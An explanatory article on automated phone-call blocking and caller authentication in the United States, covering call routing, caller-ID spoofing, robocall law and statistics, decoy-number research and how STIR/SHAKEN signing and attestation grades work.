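# Automated call blocking and caller authentication as a case of machine gatekeeping

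## How a phone call travels and who can stop it

Automated call blocking uses software to decide which phone calls reach the person dialled. Phone companies run it inside their networks, based largely on scores from specialist analytics firms, and handset makers build more of it into the phone. It is used alongside caller authentication, in which the company that puts a call on the network digitally signs the caller's number and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. Both are responses to robocalls, which are calls that an autodialler places or that carry a recorded or artificial voice. Robocalls can be legal and welcome, as when schools announce closures or clinics send appointment reminders.

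Americans received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, a six-year high and roughly seven or eight per person, according to *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026). They reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud that year, and the true figure is presumably higher, since not every victim files a report. The United States has 471 million retail phone connections, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the country's telecoms regulator, lists 10,872 companies that handle voice calls in its register. Both figures come from the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules on those companies.

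### From a clinic to a patient's mobile

Suppose a clinic wants to remind a patient about Thursday's appointment. Its reminder software starts the call by sending an INVITE, the first message in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up calls on internet-based networks. The INVITE has a "To" field for the patient's number and a "From" field for the number the patient should see. In *Who's Calling?*, a 2020 study of robocalls, Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues point out that the caller's own equipment fills in both fields. The clinic enters the number of its reception desk because it wants patients to ring back there.

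The first phone company to handle a call, the originating provider, knows more about the caller than any company further along. It has the name on the account, a billing address and a payment record, and it knows which phone numbers it has given the customer.

Even so, the account may not be in the clinic's name. A practice may buy scheduling software whose maker has added automated reminders and has its own contract with a phone company. Numeracle, a firm that sells caller-identity services, described this case to the FCC in 2023 and asked whether the software maker counts as a phone company with its own duties. Numeracle said nobody could tell. The FCC cites the example as evidence of confusion in the industry, and proposes to call a company "originating" only if its own facilities place the call on the network. A reseller that deals directly with the end user would become an "initiating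 provider". Under these definitions too, the company that puts the reminder on the network may know the software maker well but know nothing about the clinic.

If the patient uses the same phone company as the clinic, the call has nearly arrived. Otherwise it passes through one or more intermediate providers, which carry traffic between other phone companies. An intermediate provider has the two phone numbers, the time of the call and the identity of the company that handed it over, but it has no dealings with the clinic. To find the source of a suspicious call, investigators therefore have to work backwards from each company to the one before it, a procedure called traceback. Prasad and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a single traceback could take dozens of hours. If the clinic had hired a call centre abroad, the call would also pass through a gateway provider, the first US company to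 receive it, which would know little beyond the identity of the foreign carrier.

A call's route can determine whether its digital signature reaches the patient's phone company, because the signature travels inside the SIP message. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) gives the example of a network of six providers in which a call can take two routes from the first to the last. One route uses SIP on every link. On the other, the call leaves SIP after the first hop and travels the rest of the way over older circuit-switched links, because one company on the route still runs a legacy network. Neither the clinic nor the patient knows which route the call takes.

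The terminating provider delivers the call; in telephony, to terminate a call is to connect it. The patient is this company's customer, but it knows the clinic only through the signalling. If the patient's screen shows a name beside the number, the name came from a database rather than from the call itself. The terminating provider looked up the number and found a text of at most 15 characters. A false number will bring up the wrong name or none.

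None of these companies knows what the clinic is going to say. Prasad and colleagues note that carriers are not allowed to listen to their subscribers' calls, so they have to judge calls by metadata (which number is calling which, how often, and through which companies) and by the complaints people make afterwards. An email filter can scan a message before delivering it, but a phone network has to block or connect a call before the caller has said anything.

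### Why the number on the screen could be false

Older phone networks set up calls with Signaling System No. 7 (SS7). Engineers devised it in the 1970s, and *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that nearly all wireless carriers still supported it. Neither SS7 nor SIP has a built-in check that the calling number is true, so the next company passes on whatever number the sending company states.

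This arrangement was reasonable for decades. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014), a paper for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, notes that there were few carriers, everyone could identify them, and those that misbehaved faced effective legal sanctions. Some countries also required accurate numbers by regulation. Internet calling, or voice over IP (VoIP), undermined these safeguards. A VoIP provider need not be a traditional carrier, and it may be outside the country whose numbers its customers display. It can be another company's customer on one call and a carrier on the next, so the old distinction between subscribers and trusted carriers became much less useful.

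SIP also made it easy to enter a false number. Its designers borrowed much of its syntax from HTTP, the protocol of web pages, and left the header that holds the caller's number unprotected. A caller who wants to show somebody else's number needs only a provider that does not check the "From" field, which Prasad and colleagues call the most common method. Many providers deliberately leave the field open and sell this as a feature to businesses that want to display a main number rented from a different phone company.

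Spoofing means showing a number other than the one a call comes from, and it has honest uses. US law forbids it only when the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Peterson and colleagues give the example of doctors who call patients from their own mobiles and want the office number to appear, so that patients do not call them at home. A call centre shows the number of the company it works for. Until August 2011, every call from the offices of *The New York Times* displayed 111-111-1111, which kept reporters' extensions out of their sources' call logs. The newspaper stopped partly because the law was about to change and partly because many companies had started to block the number, an early case of a crude filter blocking legitimate calls.

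A ban on all substitution would therefore restrict doctors and newspapers. Peterson and colleagues argue that it would also do little to stop criminals, since people already committing fraud are unlikely to be deterred by one more offence.

Falling prices turned a known weakness into a mass problem. In the early 2000s, spoofing a number required a specialised digital line, and most people who did it were debt collectors, private investigators and police. In September 2004, the company Star38 began offering spoofing through a website. It closed within about a year, but imitators followed, and today a caller needs only free software and an account with a lenient VoIP provider. The calls cost almost nothing, because providers offer unlimited calling at flat rates and don't charge for unanswered calls. In one fraud that depends on unanswered calls being free, the caller lets thousands of phones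 ring once, hangs up, and waits for people to call back a number that bills them several dollars a minute.

Peterson and colleagues separate two reasons for showing a false number. Impersonators want to pass for someone in particular, such as a bank, while other callers only want to stay anonymous and keep switching numbers so that nobody can block or trace them. Checking the caller's right to a number works well against impersonation but much less well against anonymity, because a robocaller can rent a large pool of genuine numbers and use each one briefly. Prasad and colleagues found that the two practices look identical at the receiving end. They collected unsolicited calls on up to 66,606 phone lines over 11 months, grouped the recordings into campaigns, and found that most campaigns rarely used the same number twice. A list of bad numbers quickly becomes outdated against callers like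 these, and a valid signature on each call would not reveal them. The remaining tools are statistical judgement about how a number is used and checks on who gets numbers.

### Four places to stop a call

The originating provider can act earliest. It can turn a customer away, or refuse to send calls with a "From" number the customer has no right to use. It also sees all of the customer's outgoing calls, so it can easily spot a sudden run of ten thousand very short ones. But Numeracle told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity" and that nobody should rely on them to vet callers. Numeracle has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such vetting, though carriers do earn money from the traffic they would have to refuse.

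Intermediate providers, including gateway providers, carry calls from many callers they do not know. They can still block calls that show a number no genuine call should show, such as one that only receives calls. A 2025 FCC order requires every US provider along the path to block calls showing numbers on a do-not-originate list of this kind. An intermediate provider can also refuse all calls from a particular neighbouring provider, but if the clinic's phone company has let in a few fraudsters, this blocks the clinic's reminders along with the fraudulent calls.

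Most of the statistical judgement happens at the terminating provider. It can compare the calls that millions of subscribers receive, and so notice that a number that was silent last week has rung forty thousand people since Monday. Large carriers leave much of this work to analytics firms. In 2020, AT&T worked with Hiya, T-Mobile with First Orion, and Verizon, Sprint and U.S. Cellular with TNS, according to an FCC report quoted at the time by Commsrisk, a telecoms trade site. The FCC's *Consumer Guide* lists all three firms among its resources on call blocking. Because carriers use different firms, the same reminder from a clinic may ring normally on one patient's phone, carry a warning such as "Scam Likely" on another's, and never reach a third.

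The call reaches the handset last. The handset has the patient's contacts, call history and settings, and any label her phone company has sent, but no information about other people's calls. It can silence the call or let it ring. It can also have an assistant answer and ask who is calling and why, so it is the only place where a machine can learn something about the call's content before the patient picks up.

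As a call moves along this path, the companies handling it know less about the caller and more about the recipient. The clinic's phone company could confirm that the caller is a clinic, if it has checked, but only the patient's end has a record that she called the clinic last week. A signature is an attempt to send some of what is known about the caller forward to the people who have to decide how to handle the call. The FCC faced the same division of knowledge and control when it planned to grade phone companies for the public. In its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026), the agency proposes to rate only companies with retail customers and concedes that a consumer's provider "does not control every stage" of a call's life.

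### Gatekeeping

Gatekeeping here means that a third party decides whether a message reaches its recipient, before the recipient knows about it. A terminating provider that drops a clinic's call to a patient because of a score is a gatekeeper in the full sense. So is an intermediate provider that refuses the traffic, even though it has no relationship with the clinic or the patient. A patient who sees the call and lets it ring is not subject to gatekeeping, nor is one who has put the clinic's number on her own block list.

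With labels and assistants, it is less clear who decides whether a call gets through. When a phone rings with "Scam Likely" on the screen, the patient still chooses whether to answer, but she sees a stranger's opinion first. If she has set her phone to silence such calls, the label determines whether it rings. An assistant that questions callers runs because she left it on, but a company wrote its rules for letting callers through.

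What the recipient knows matters because it skews the evidence. People notice a scam call that gets through, and some complain. A patient whose clinic's call was blocked has no reason to complain until she misses the appointment, and the clinic may assume nobody answered unless its phone company passes back a notice of the block. Wrongly blocked calls therefore produce very few reports, while scam calls that get through produce a steady stream. As late as September 2026, the FCC was asking the public where it might find good data on wrongly blocked calls.

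### Timeline

- November 2017: The FCC permits phone companies to block calls from numbers that cannot be genuine, such as unassigned ones.
- June 2019: The FCC rules that companies may block suspected robocalls by default, provided customers can opt out.
- December 2019: Congress passes the TRACED Act, the law behind compulsory call signing.
- July 2020: The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2020) shields companies from liability for certain good-faith blocking.
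- April and June 2021: The FCC opens its register of providers, the Robocall Mitigation Database, and call signing becomes compulsory on internet-based networks, with some extensions.
- May 2022: The FCC extends call signing to gateway providers.
- February 2025: The FCC extends do-not-originate blocking to every US provider in the call path.
- October 2025: The FCC proposes that phones show a verified caller name with the best-attested calls.
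- April to July 2026: The FCC proposes stricter checks on callers (April), on providers and their signatures (May) and on the register (July).
- November 2026: The FCC votes to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, as Phillips reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026).

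## Illegal, unwanted and unrecognised calls

A company that blocks calls has to decide what to block. People use "spam" loosely for calls that break the law, calls the recipient does not want, and calls from numbers the recipient does not recognise. These categories are easy to confuse because a fraudster's call from a false number fits all three, but many calls fit only one or two.

### Three targets for a filter

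Most US law on illegal calls comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that the act forbids autodialled and prerecorded calls to mobile phones unless there is an emergency or the recipient has consented. If the call contains advertising, the consent must be in writing. People can put their numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, which makes sales calls to those numbers illegal, even when dialled by hand by a live person, unless the recipient has agreed in writing or already does business with the caller. Telemarketers may generally call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. local time.

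Whether a call is legal therefore depends largely on facts outside the call. Two people can receive the same recorded sales pitch a minute apart, and only one of the calls may be legal because only one person agreed to receive them by ticking a box on a website.

The person who receives a call decides whether it is wanted, and the law gives people some ways to enforce that decision. They can join the National Do Not Call Registry, which holds 258 million active registrations, and anyone who has consented to automated calls can withdraw that consent. However, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), callers must honour a withdrawal within a reasonable time, up to 10 business days, so a reminder that arrives the next morning may be unwanted but still legal. A patient may also be glad of an automated call saying that a prescription is ready, even if the call is illegal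 because the pharmacy never obtained proper consent.

Recognition depends on what the recipient remembers or has saved. The common advice not to answer unknown callers relies on it, and WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) calls this advice the best defence against scams. However, people who follow it also miss first calls from a new employer or a hospital ward, and it fails when a scammer displays the number of the recipient's own bank.

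Whether a recipient has consented to a call and whether she recognises the caller are facts that somebody else could in principle check. Only the question of whether she wants the call depends on her preferences, so a neighbour with the same consents on file and the same contacts might feel differently about the same call.

A filter cannot directly measure whether a call is illegal, unwanted or unrecognised. Legality can depend on consent, which is recorded in the caller's files, or on what the caller says and intends, in the case of fraud. Even the limit on calling hours is hard to enforce from call records, because it applies to telemarketers and a time stamp does not show whether a call is selling anything. Recognition comes closest to being measurable because the handset stores the recipient's contacts, but people also recognise callers they never saved. The only direct evidence that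 a call was unwanted comes afterwards, when a few people complain.

Chile has tried to supply some of the missing information through number prefixes. Altwlkany and colleagues report that since August 2025, commercial calls there must carry the prefix 600 if the recipient has an existing relationship with the company and 809 if the call is unsolicited. A filter can rely on these prefixes only when callers follow the rule.

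### Six hard cases

The legal entries below follow the Congressional Research Service's summary of US rules. The other two columns are what one would ordinarily expect.

| Call | Lawful? | Wanted? | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-closure message | Yes, with consent | By parents | Not if an outside service places it from its own number |
| Debt collector's call | Yes, within debt-collection rules | Rarely | Rarely |
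| Government survey | Generally | Few people ask for one | Almost never |
| Bank's fraud alert | Yes, with consent | Yes, urgently | Sometimes |
| Doctor showing the hospital's main number | Yes | Yes | If the patient saved that number |
| Political robocall to a mobile | Yes, with consent, if it identifies the caller | By some | Rarely |

The school's message rings thousands of phones within minutes, perhaps at six in the morning, and a fraud campaign could leave a very similar call record. If a parent gives up her number and a stranger gets it, the next closure message reaches someone who never consented and has no child at the school, although nothing about the call itself has changed. The FCC set up a database of reassigned numbers so callers can check for this.

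A filter aimed at illegal calls should let a lawful debt collector through, while one aimed at unwanted calls should usually block the same collector. Better data would not resolve this difference, because both filters could be working perfectly. A survey call mostly benefits the people who use the results, so the recipient's wishes are a poor measure of the harm done by blocking the call.

The bank's alert is hard to tell from a scam because criminals copy it. Altwlkany and colleagues published the transcript of a scam call that reports a $499 charge for an Amazon Prime renewal and invites the listener to press 1 to cancel. A genuine alert about a suspicious charge could use much the same words. The Croatian police advise people to ignore any callback number given in such a call and look up the organisation's official number. This is safe whether or not the alert is real.

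The doctor's call is spoofing and is lawful only because it has no harmful purpose. Purpose also mattered in a political case. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in 2024, Steve Kramer sent voters a recorded message that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of an uninvolved local political operative. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the misleading caller ID and noted that the recipients had not consented to the calls. A campaign that sends a recorded message to consenting supporters and displays its office number could legally produce similar call traffic.

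### How many calls there are

The most widely quoted robocall counts are monthly estimates from YouMail, a call-protection company, and they include wanted calls. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives YouMail's total for 2025 as 52.5 billion, down from 52.8 billion in 2024. The monthly figure fell to just under 3.8 billion in October 2025 but was back at 4.1 billion in December.

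*Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), published by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, also uses YouMail data but counts only scam and telemarketing calls, about 57% of all robocalls. It reports an average of 2.56 billion of these calls a month from January to September 2025. The same average for 2024 was 2.14 billion. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a later PIRG figure of 15.6% for the rise over the whole of 2025, which implies a full-year average closer to 2.47 billion a month. The number of probably unwanted robocalls therefore rose by about a sixth in 2025, while the total number of robocalls barely changed.

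These labels can change when figures are repeated. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls* puts the 2025 total at more than 29.6 billion "scam robocalls and texts". PIRG's figures imply almost exactly that many scam and telemarketing calls for the year. If the number came from PIRG, the department has labelled telemarketing calls, some of them legal, as scams and described a count of calls as including texts.

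YouMail judges which calls are "unwanted" by category, so its total is an estimate. Its other categories include payment reminders and notifications, which Telecompetitor's *Robocalls drop month over month and year over year in January* (2026) describes as often welcome, but YouMail cannot know how each recipient felt about each reminder.

Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, the most in a year and 15% above the October low, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 2.13 billion of them, or 49%, which is well below the 2025 average even though the total has been climbing.

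Blocking companies also publish counts of the calls they block. According to Nomorobo's *Annual report 2025* (2026), the firm blocked 86 million unwanted robocalls for its customers in 2025. Such a count can rise because there are more bad calls, more customers or a stricter filter, and it probably also includes any legitimate calls the filter blocks by mistake.

### Complaints and losses

Complaint totals count only people who were annoyed enough to file one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that runs the Do Not Call Registry, received about 5 million complaints in fiscal 2021, 2.09 million in 2024 and more than 2.6 million in 2025. KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* reports that the latest national rise was about 26% and followed three years of decline. Nearly all of the increase came from robocalls, whose share of complaints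 rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. Robocall complaints therefore rose by roughly 45%, while other complaints stayed near a million.

Complaints to the FCC followed a fairly similar pattern to those made to the FTC, falling steeply after 2021 and then partly rebounding. The FCC's published series stops at 2024, before the FTC's increase, but three of its four categories had already risen that year. Complaints about sales calls to numbers on the registry, for instance, rose from 57,917 to 73,028. Complaints about autodialled and prerecorded calls (a category that also includes junk faxes) were still lower in 2024, at 33,137, than in 2021, at 46,189. Only spoofing complaints kept falling, to about half their 2021 level. The FCC's categories should not be added up, since a single complaint can count in three of them.

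Neither series is a good measure of the number of bad calls. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* states that its statistics are based on unverified complaints, not a survey. The FTC received fewer than one robocall complaint for every 18,000 scam and telemarketing calls in 2025, using PIRG's implied total for that year. A small change in people's willingness to complain could therefore change the complaint figures substantially even if the calls stayed the same. Surveys include people who never file a complaint, but their results depend on what each respondent considers a scam. Murray and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 31% of American adults say they get at least one scam call a day.

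Loss figures vary for similar reasons. The $1.1 billion in reported phone-fraud losses for 2025 includes losses to both live callers and robocalls. The median loss was $1,835. Murray and colleagues give an average of $3,690 for the first half of that year, about twice the median, presumably because a few victims lost very large sums. WJR reports an average of $3,973 for the first half of 2026. The Oregon Department of Justice's "nearly $2 billion" covers texts as well as calls, and the Congressional Research Service's figure of over $3.5 billion is for imposter scams, which most often began with a text message.

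### What decoy numbers recorded

Altwlkany and colleagues, who work at the communications company Infobip, monitored unused phone numbers instead of relying on complaints. On a typical day they had 11,751 such numbers in the United States and 101,913 elsewhere. They did not advertise the numbers or call from them, so in principle only mass callers and people who misdialled should have rung them. The system ran from June 2025 to February 2026, with a long break in the summer and a short one in November.

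For part of that time it rejected every call and logged the caller's number, the number called and the time. In the other mode it answered, warned the caller that it would record, and started recording after five seconds if the caller stayed on the line. To remove misdials, the researchers dropped every caller ID that appeared only once, which left 8.7 million records of rejected calls to numbers in 65 countries. This filter protects private callers, but it also removes robocallers who use a number only once, which Prasad and colleagues had found to be common.

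US numbers made up about a tenth of the pool but received 95.1% of the calls. Over the whole period, each available US number received an average of 692.6 calls, or between two and three a day, while each number abroad received an average of 4.25, or one every two months. In both groups the calls clustered in weekday business hours. Nine in ten calls displayed a number from the recipient's own country, which suggests that callers often fake local numbers. Of more than half a million caller IDs, only 119 appeared in both the US and the foreign records.

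The kind of numbers Infobip had may have inflated the ratio of more than 160 to 1. Calls reached 240,163 different US numbers during the study, but only about 12,000 were in the pool at any time. The US numbers must therefore have been replaced many times, while the pool abroad hardly changed. Numbers that change hands quickly may receive calls meant for recent holders, which would inflate the US rate. The difference is large enough that it would probably remain after correcting for this.

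The recordings are a less reliable sample than the logs because call volume fell sharply, sometimes to a tenth, when the system began to answer calls. Robocallers' software may have detected the recorded warning and stopped calling those numbers. Only about a quarter of the US recordings contained speech, compared with 41% of those from other countries. Among the calls with enough speech to classify, financial offers and demands made up 59.7% abroad and 29.7% in the United States, where technical-support scams were more common. A third of the US messages gave a callback number, but hardly any of the foreign ones did.

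Some of the recorded calls were clearly legitimate. A public works department announced a drop-off day for hazardous household waste, and a Chicago alderman invited neighbours to a community meeting and turkey giveaway. The researchers labelled one group of 40 Spanish-language calls "political spam", but its most typical words ("important", "mayor", "performance", "opinion") would also fit a lawful opinion poll. Calls to a decoy number are unsolicited but not necessarily illegal, and other people on the alderman's list may have wanted the invitation.

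Decoy numbers reveal very little about wanted calls, because nobody uses them to deal with a doctor, bank or school. A clinic that rings only its own patients will appear in the data only if it has an outdated number, and then it will look like any other unsolicited caller. The study can therefore estimate how much unsolicited traffic reaches a number, but not what share of a real person's calls is unwanted. Anyone who builds a filter from such records has millions of examples of calls it might block, but almost none of calls it must let through.

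## What a signed caller ID proves

Unlike call records, call signing gives a filter a statement from the company that deals directly with the caller. The system used in the United States is called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is a set of protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is a set of rules for using those protocols from two phone industry groups, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum.

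### How a company signs a call

*Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) requires the clinic's phone company to do two things before it signs the INVITE from the clinic's reminder software. The company must confirm that it has the authority to vouch for the number in the "From" field, and then authenticate the customer, for instance through the login that the clinic's phone system uses. Whether the customer may show that number is "a matter of local policy", so each company decides how to find out.

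The company then builds a token, the PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token). The token's header gives its type, the signing method and the web address of the company's certificate. The payload has five fields, and Wendt and Barnes (2019), in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*, give this sample:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning | What the receiving company can compare it with |
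|---|---|---|---|
| attest | A | The grade the signing company gives the call | Nothing |
| dest | 12155550131 | The number called | The called number in the INVITE |
| iat | 1443208345 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 25 September 2015, 19:12:25 GMT) | The date in the INVITE and its own clock |
| orig | 12155550121 | The number the caller shows | The calling number in the INVITE |
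| origid | 123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000 | A code for the point where the call entered the signing company's network | Nothing |

The signer sends the grade and the origin code to the reader. The code is meant to help with tracebacks. Wendt and Barnes recommend a fresh one for every call, so that only the signer can tell whether two calls came from the same place. Otherwise, people who receive calls could work out that certain callers share a gateway. Using fresh codes protects the signer's customers, but a terminating provider then cannot use them to link a run of bad calls to one source without the signer's help.

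To sign the token, the company runs the header and payload through a hash function, which reduces them to a 256-bit number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character. It then combines that number with its private key to produce the signature, which is a pair of numbers. In the standard method, ES256, the private key is a secret whole number d, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on an elliptic curve to itself d times. Only someone who knows d can produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check it by putting the pair and the hash into an equation, which holds only if the signature belongs to that exact text. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can work out d from the public key.

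The INVITE carries the signed token in a SIP header named Identity. When it arrives, the patient's phone company downloads the certificate from the address in the header, unless it has kept a copy from an earlier call. It checks that an approved authority issued the certificate and that the token is fresh, with 60 seconds as the recommended limit. Then it tests the signature against the numbers in the INVITE. It must not rely on the calling number inside the token alone, because a fraudster could copy a token from a bank's genuine call into another. A copied token therefore works only for a call that shows the same number to the same recipient within about a minute.

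A failed check does not prove fraud, because companies along the route sometimes rewrite parts of the message, such as the date, and this can break the signature on a legitimate call. Peterson and colleagues let the receiving company decide how to treat a call that passes, so even a verified call may not be connected.

Every company that handles a signed call can read its token and see who is calling whom. The signature only shows whether somebody has changed the token. *PASSporT* (Wendt and Peterson, 2018) defines the token as ordinary text in JSON, a common data format, which the sender converts to base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The paper's sample token begins with "eyJhbGci", which decodes to the first characters of the header, a bracket and the word "alg". The FCC's May 2026 proposal is therefore wrong to describe the signing company as "encrypting" information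 into the token, which the receiving company then "decrypts".

### Who may sign

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so the receiving company needs a reason to trust the certificate. ATIS's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2026) divides the work of establishing that trust among three kinds of organisation. A Governance Authority sets the rules on who may obtain certificates. A Policy Administrator applies the rules, admits phone companies and keeps a list of approved certification authorities for receiving companies to check. The certification authorities issue the certificates. In the United States, the Policy Administrator is iconectiv, which had approved 11 certification authorities by April 2026, according to the FCC.

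A phone company first registers with iconectiv and receives a Service Provider Code token, a credential separate from the tokens on individual calls. It then generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and sends the public one and the credential to a certification authority, which returns a certificate. Certificates expire, so the company has to present its credential again periodically. The Governance Authority can revoke the credential.

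Under the ATIS rules, this credential contains a single code that identifies the company, and no phone numbers. The underlying internet standard allows narrower certificates, and one of its examples covers only the thousand numbers from 1-215-555-1000 to 1-215-555-1999. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* describes American certificates as if they tied providers to particular numbers or ranges. In practice, a company with a valid certificate can sign a call that shows any number, and the signature will pass.

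A phone company may pay a specialist to do the signing. Under an FCC rule in force since September 2025, it must still choose the grade itself and use its own certificate, so that the signature identifies the company responsible.

The ATIS model assumes one Governance Authority for each country or region. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* gives reasons to doubt that such a system can become global: other countries probably wouldn't trust certification authorities chosen in the United States, and the United States probably wouldn't trust China's. It also points out that some companies that helped write the standard went on to sell the certificates.

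### What A, B and C mean

The industry standard has three grades of attestation, and IETF's *SHAKEN* (2026), a July draft that revises the token format, keeps all three. The FCC sets out the conditions as follows:

- A, or full attestation: the signing company is responsible for putting the call on the IP network, has a direct authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer, and has established a verified association between the customer and the number shown.
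- B, or partial attestation: the company put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but it has not established the association with the number.
- C, or gateway attestation: the company has no relationship with the originator of the call, as when it receives the call from abroad. The standard also permits a C when a company cannot meet the conditions for an A or a B.

The Governance Authority's guidance nevertheless lists a C-level attestation from an originating provider as an example of improper attestation. The FCC has asked whether it should also treat the practice as improper.

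The terms "customer" and "identity" are both loose in these definitions. The customer can be a reseller or a software maker like the clinic's, not just the person or business making the call. The trade groups USTelecom and CTIA, along with Numeracle, asked the FCC to limit the word to the end user. The agency declined, partly because the change could have disrupted arrangements that the standards plainly allow. A company can therefore satisfy the identity condition by knowing which reseller sent the call. ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* also distinguishes a caller's identity as a phone number from a "real-world identity" such as a business name or postal address, a distinction that applies even when the company knows the end user.

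The "verified association" is looser still. Under the standard, "service provider policy" determines what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number, and the only warning is that a careless company may damage its reputation. Before the New Hampshire primary, Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 fake Biden calls with an A, although their caller ID was spoofed. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers it was associated with. The signing technology worked, but the grade was false. The agency now proposes that such an assurance should no longer count, and that a company may rely on having assigned the number to the customer itself.

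Companies can also have reasons to deliberately give a call the wrong grade. A higher grade makes a call look more trustworthy. ZipDX, a telecoms company, gave the FCC evidence that some providers may also grade calls too low so that the calls attract less scrutiny. The FCC is concerned that others might sell grades, for example by telling a customer that it must buy another product to get an A.

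### Four claims that people run together

A recipient who sees that a number is verified may assume that the number is in service and not made up by the caller, that the caller has the right to use it, that the caller is who they say they are, and that the caller means well. Some of these assumptions can be true of a call while others are false.

The cryptography shows only that a company with a particular certificate signed these two numbers and this grade at this time, and that nobody has changed them since. If the grade is an A, the company also vouches that the number is genuine and that its customer may use it. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* concludes that STIR/SHAKEN authenticates the carrier rather than the caller ID, which rests entirely on the carrier's "word of mouth". That is accurate, but a signed assurance is worth more than an unsigned one because the company cannot plausibly deny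 having given it, and an investigator knows which company to ask first.

An A-level attestation does not establish who the caller is. The originating provider may know, but the basic token has no field for a name, and the check on the number does not cover any display name sent with it. Verifying names requires an additional system. A phone company also has no way to certify a caller's intentions in advance.

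A scammer can rent a number under a business name, pay the bill and call through the company that supplied the number. That company put the call on the network, can identify its customer and assigned the number itself, so an A is the correct grade. The scammer then tells the patient that her bank is calling. Her phone company has still received a valid signature and an accurate grade, the highest possible. These may help investigators find the scammer later if the business name leads to a real person.

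A call centre that really works for the bank can get a lower grade. Suppose the bank gets its numbers from one carrier and the call centre places its calls through another. The second carrier knows the call centre but has no record of who holds the numbers, so it would normally give a B. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap" and notes that resellers create a similar one. All four claims are true of this call, but the B covers neither the number nor the call centre's right to show it. A filter that ranked calls by grade alone would put the scammer's call above this one.

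Delegate certificates could close part of this gap. The carrier that assigned the numbers issues a certificate for them, and the holder shows it to whichever company places the calls. That company then has evidence that the holder has the right to use the number, and can give the call an A attestation. The FCC declined in 2024 to make providers accept these certificates. It now proposes to recognise them when one phone company presents them to another, and asks whether ordinary businesses should be able to use them too. The certificates would help the bank's call centre but would not stop the scammer, who has the right to use the rented number.

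The signing company knows least about calls from abroad. Suppose the patient's daughter calls from a mobile in Spain while a fraudster overseas calls with a made-up American number. The gateway provider that receives both calls knows only which foreign carriers handed them over, so it gives each a C. The grade records who let the calls into the country, which is useful for a traceback, but it doesn't help the patient's phone company tell the daughter's call from the fraudster's.

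### Why older networks lose the signature

The older SS7 signalling has no place for a SIP header, so a company that converts a call from SIP to SS7 carries over the two phone numbers and drops the token. If a later company converts the call back to SIP, the new INVITE has no Identity header, and the company can't recreate the original because it doesn't have the signing company's private key.

Calls can also lose their tokens on modern networks. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* explains that phone companies usually end the incoming session at the edge of their network and start a new one, rather than forwarding the call as an internet router forwards packets. They do this to apply their own routing and billing, but it often strips the header.

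An intermediate provider may sign an unsigned call it receives, but only an originating provider can properly give an A or a B. The clinic's reminder might therefore start with an A and arrive with a C, or with no signature. The patient's phone company cannot tell whether an unsigned call lost its signature by accident or never had one. Fraudsters can exploit that uncertainty, and the FCC is concerned that some providers send calls over older links because those links cannot carry the signature.

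### Sending the token by another route

The industry's solution is to send the token separately over the internet, using a method called out-of-band STIR/SHAKEN that ATIS and the IETF approved in July 2021. Before a company converts a call to SS7, it posts the token to a database called a Call Placement Service, which files it under the calling and called numbers. That database copies the token to every other Call Placement Service in the country. If a company further along receives the call without its token, it looks up the two numbers, retrieves the token and puts it back into the call.

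This restores the original grade without changing the old equipment, but it considerably weakens privacy. Because the token is readable text, every database operator can see who called whom and when, for every call that goes through the system. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* points out that any provider with a valid certificate can also look up tokens for calls it has no part in, and that nobody can ensure every copy is deleted on time. The records would also let a phone company's competitors estimate its call volume and see whose traffic it carries.

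The same paper proposes a replacement, Sidecar, which keeps the databases but hides the records from the people who run them. Only companies on a call's route can find and read its record, and outsiders cannot work out which database holds it. Sidecar relies partly on an oblivious pseudorandom function, in which a server applies its secret key to a client's input without seeing the input. A record becomes permanently unreadable after its expiry time as long as at least one of the machines that handled it follows the protocol. A prototype running in several cloud regions added a fraction of a second to call set-up.

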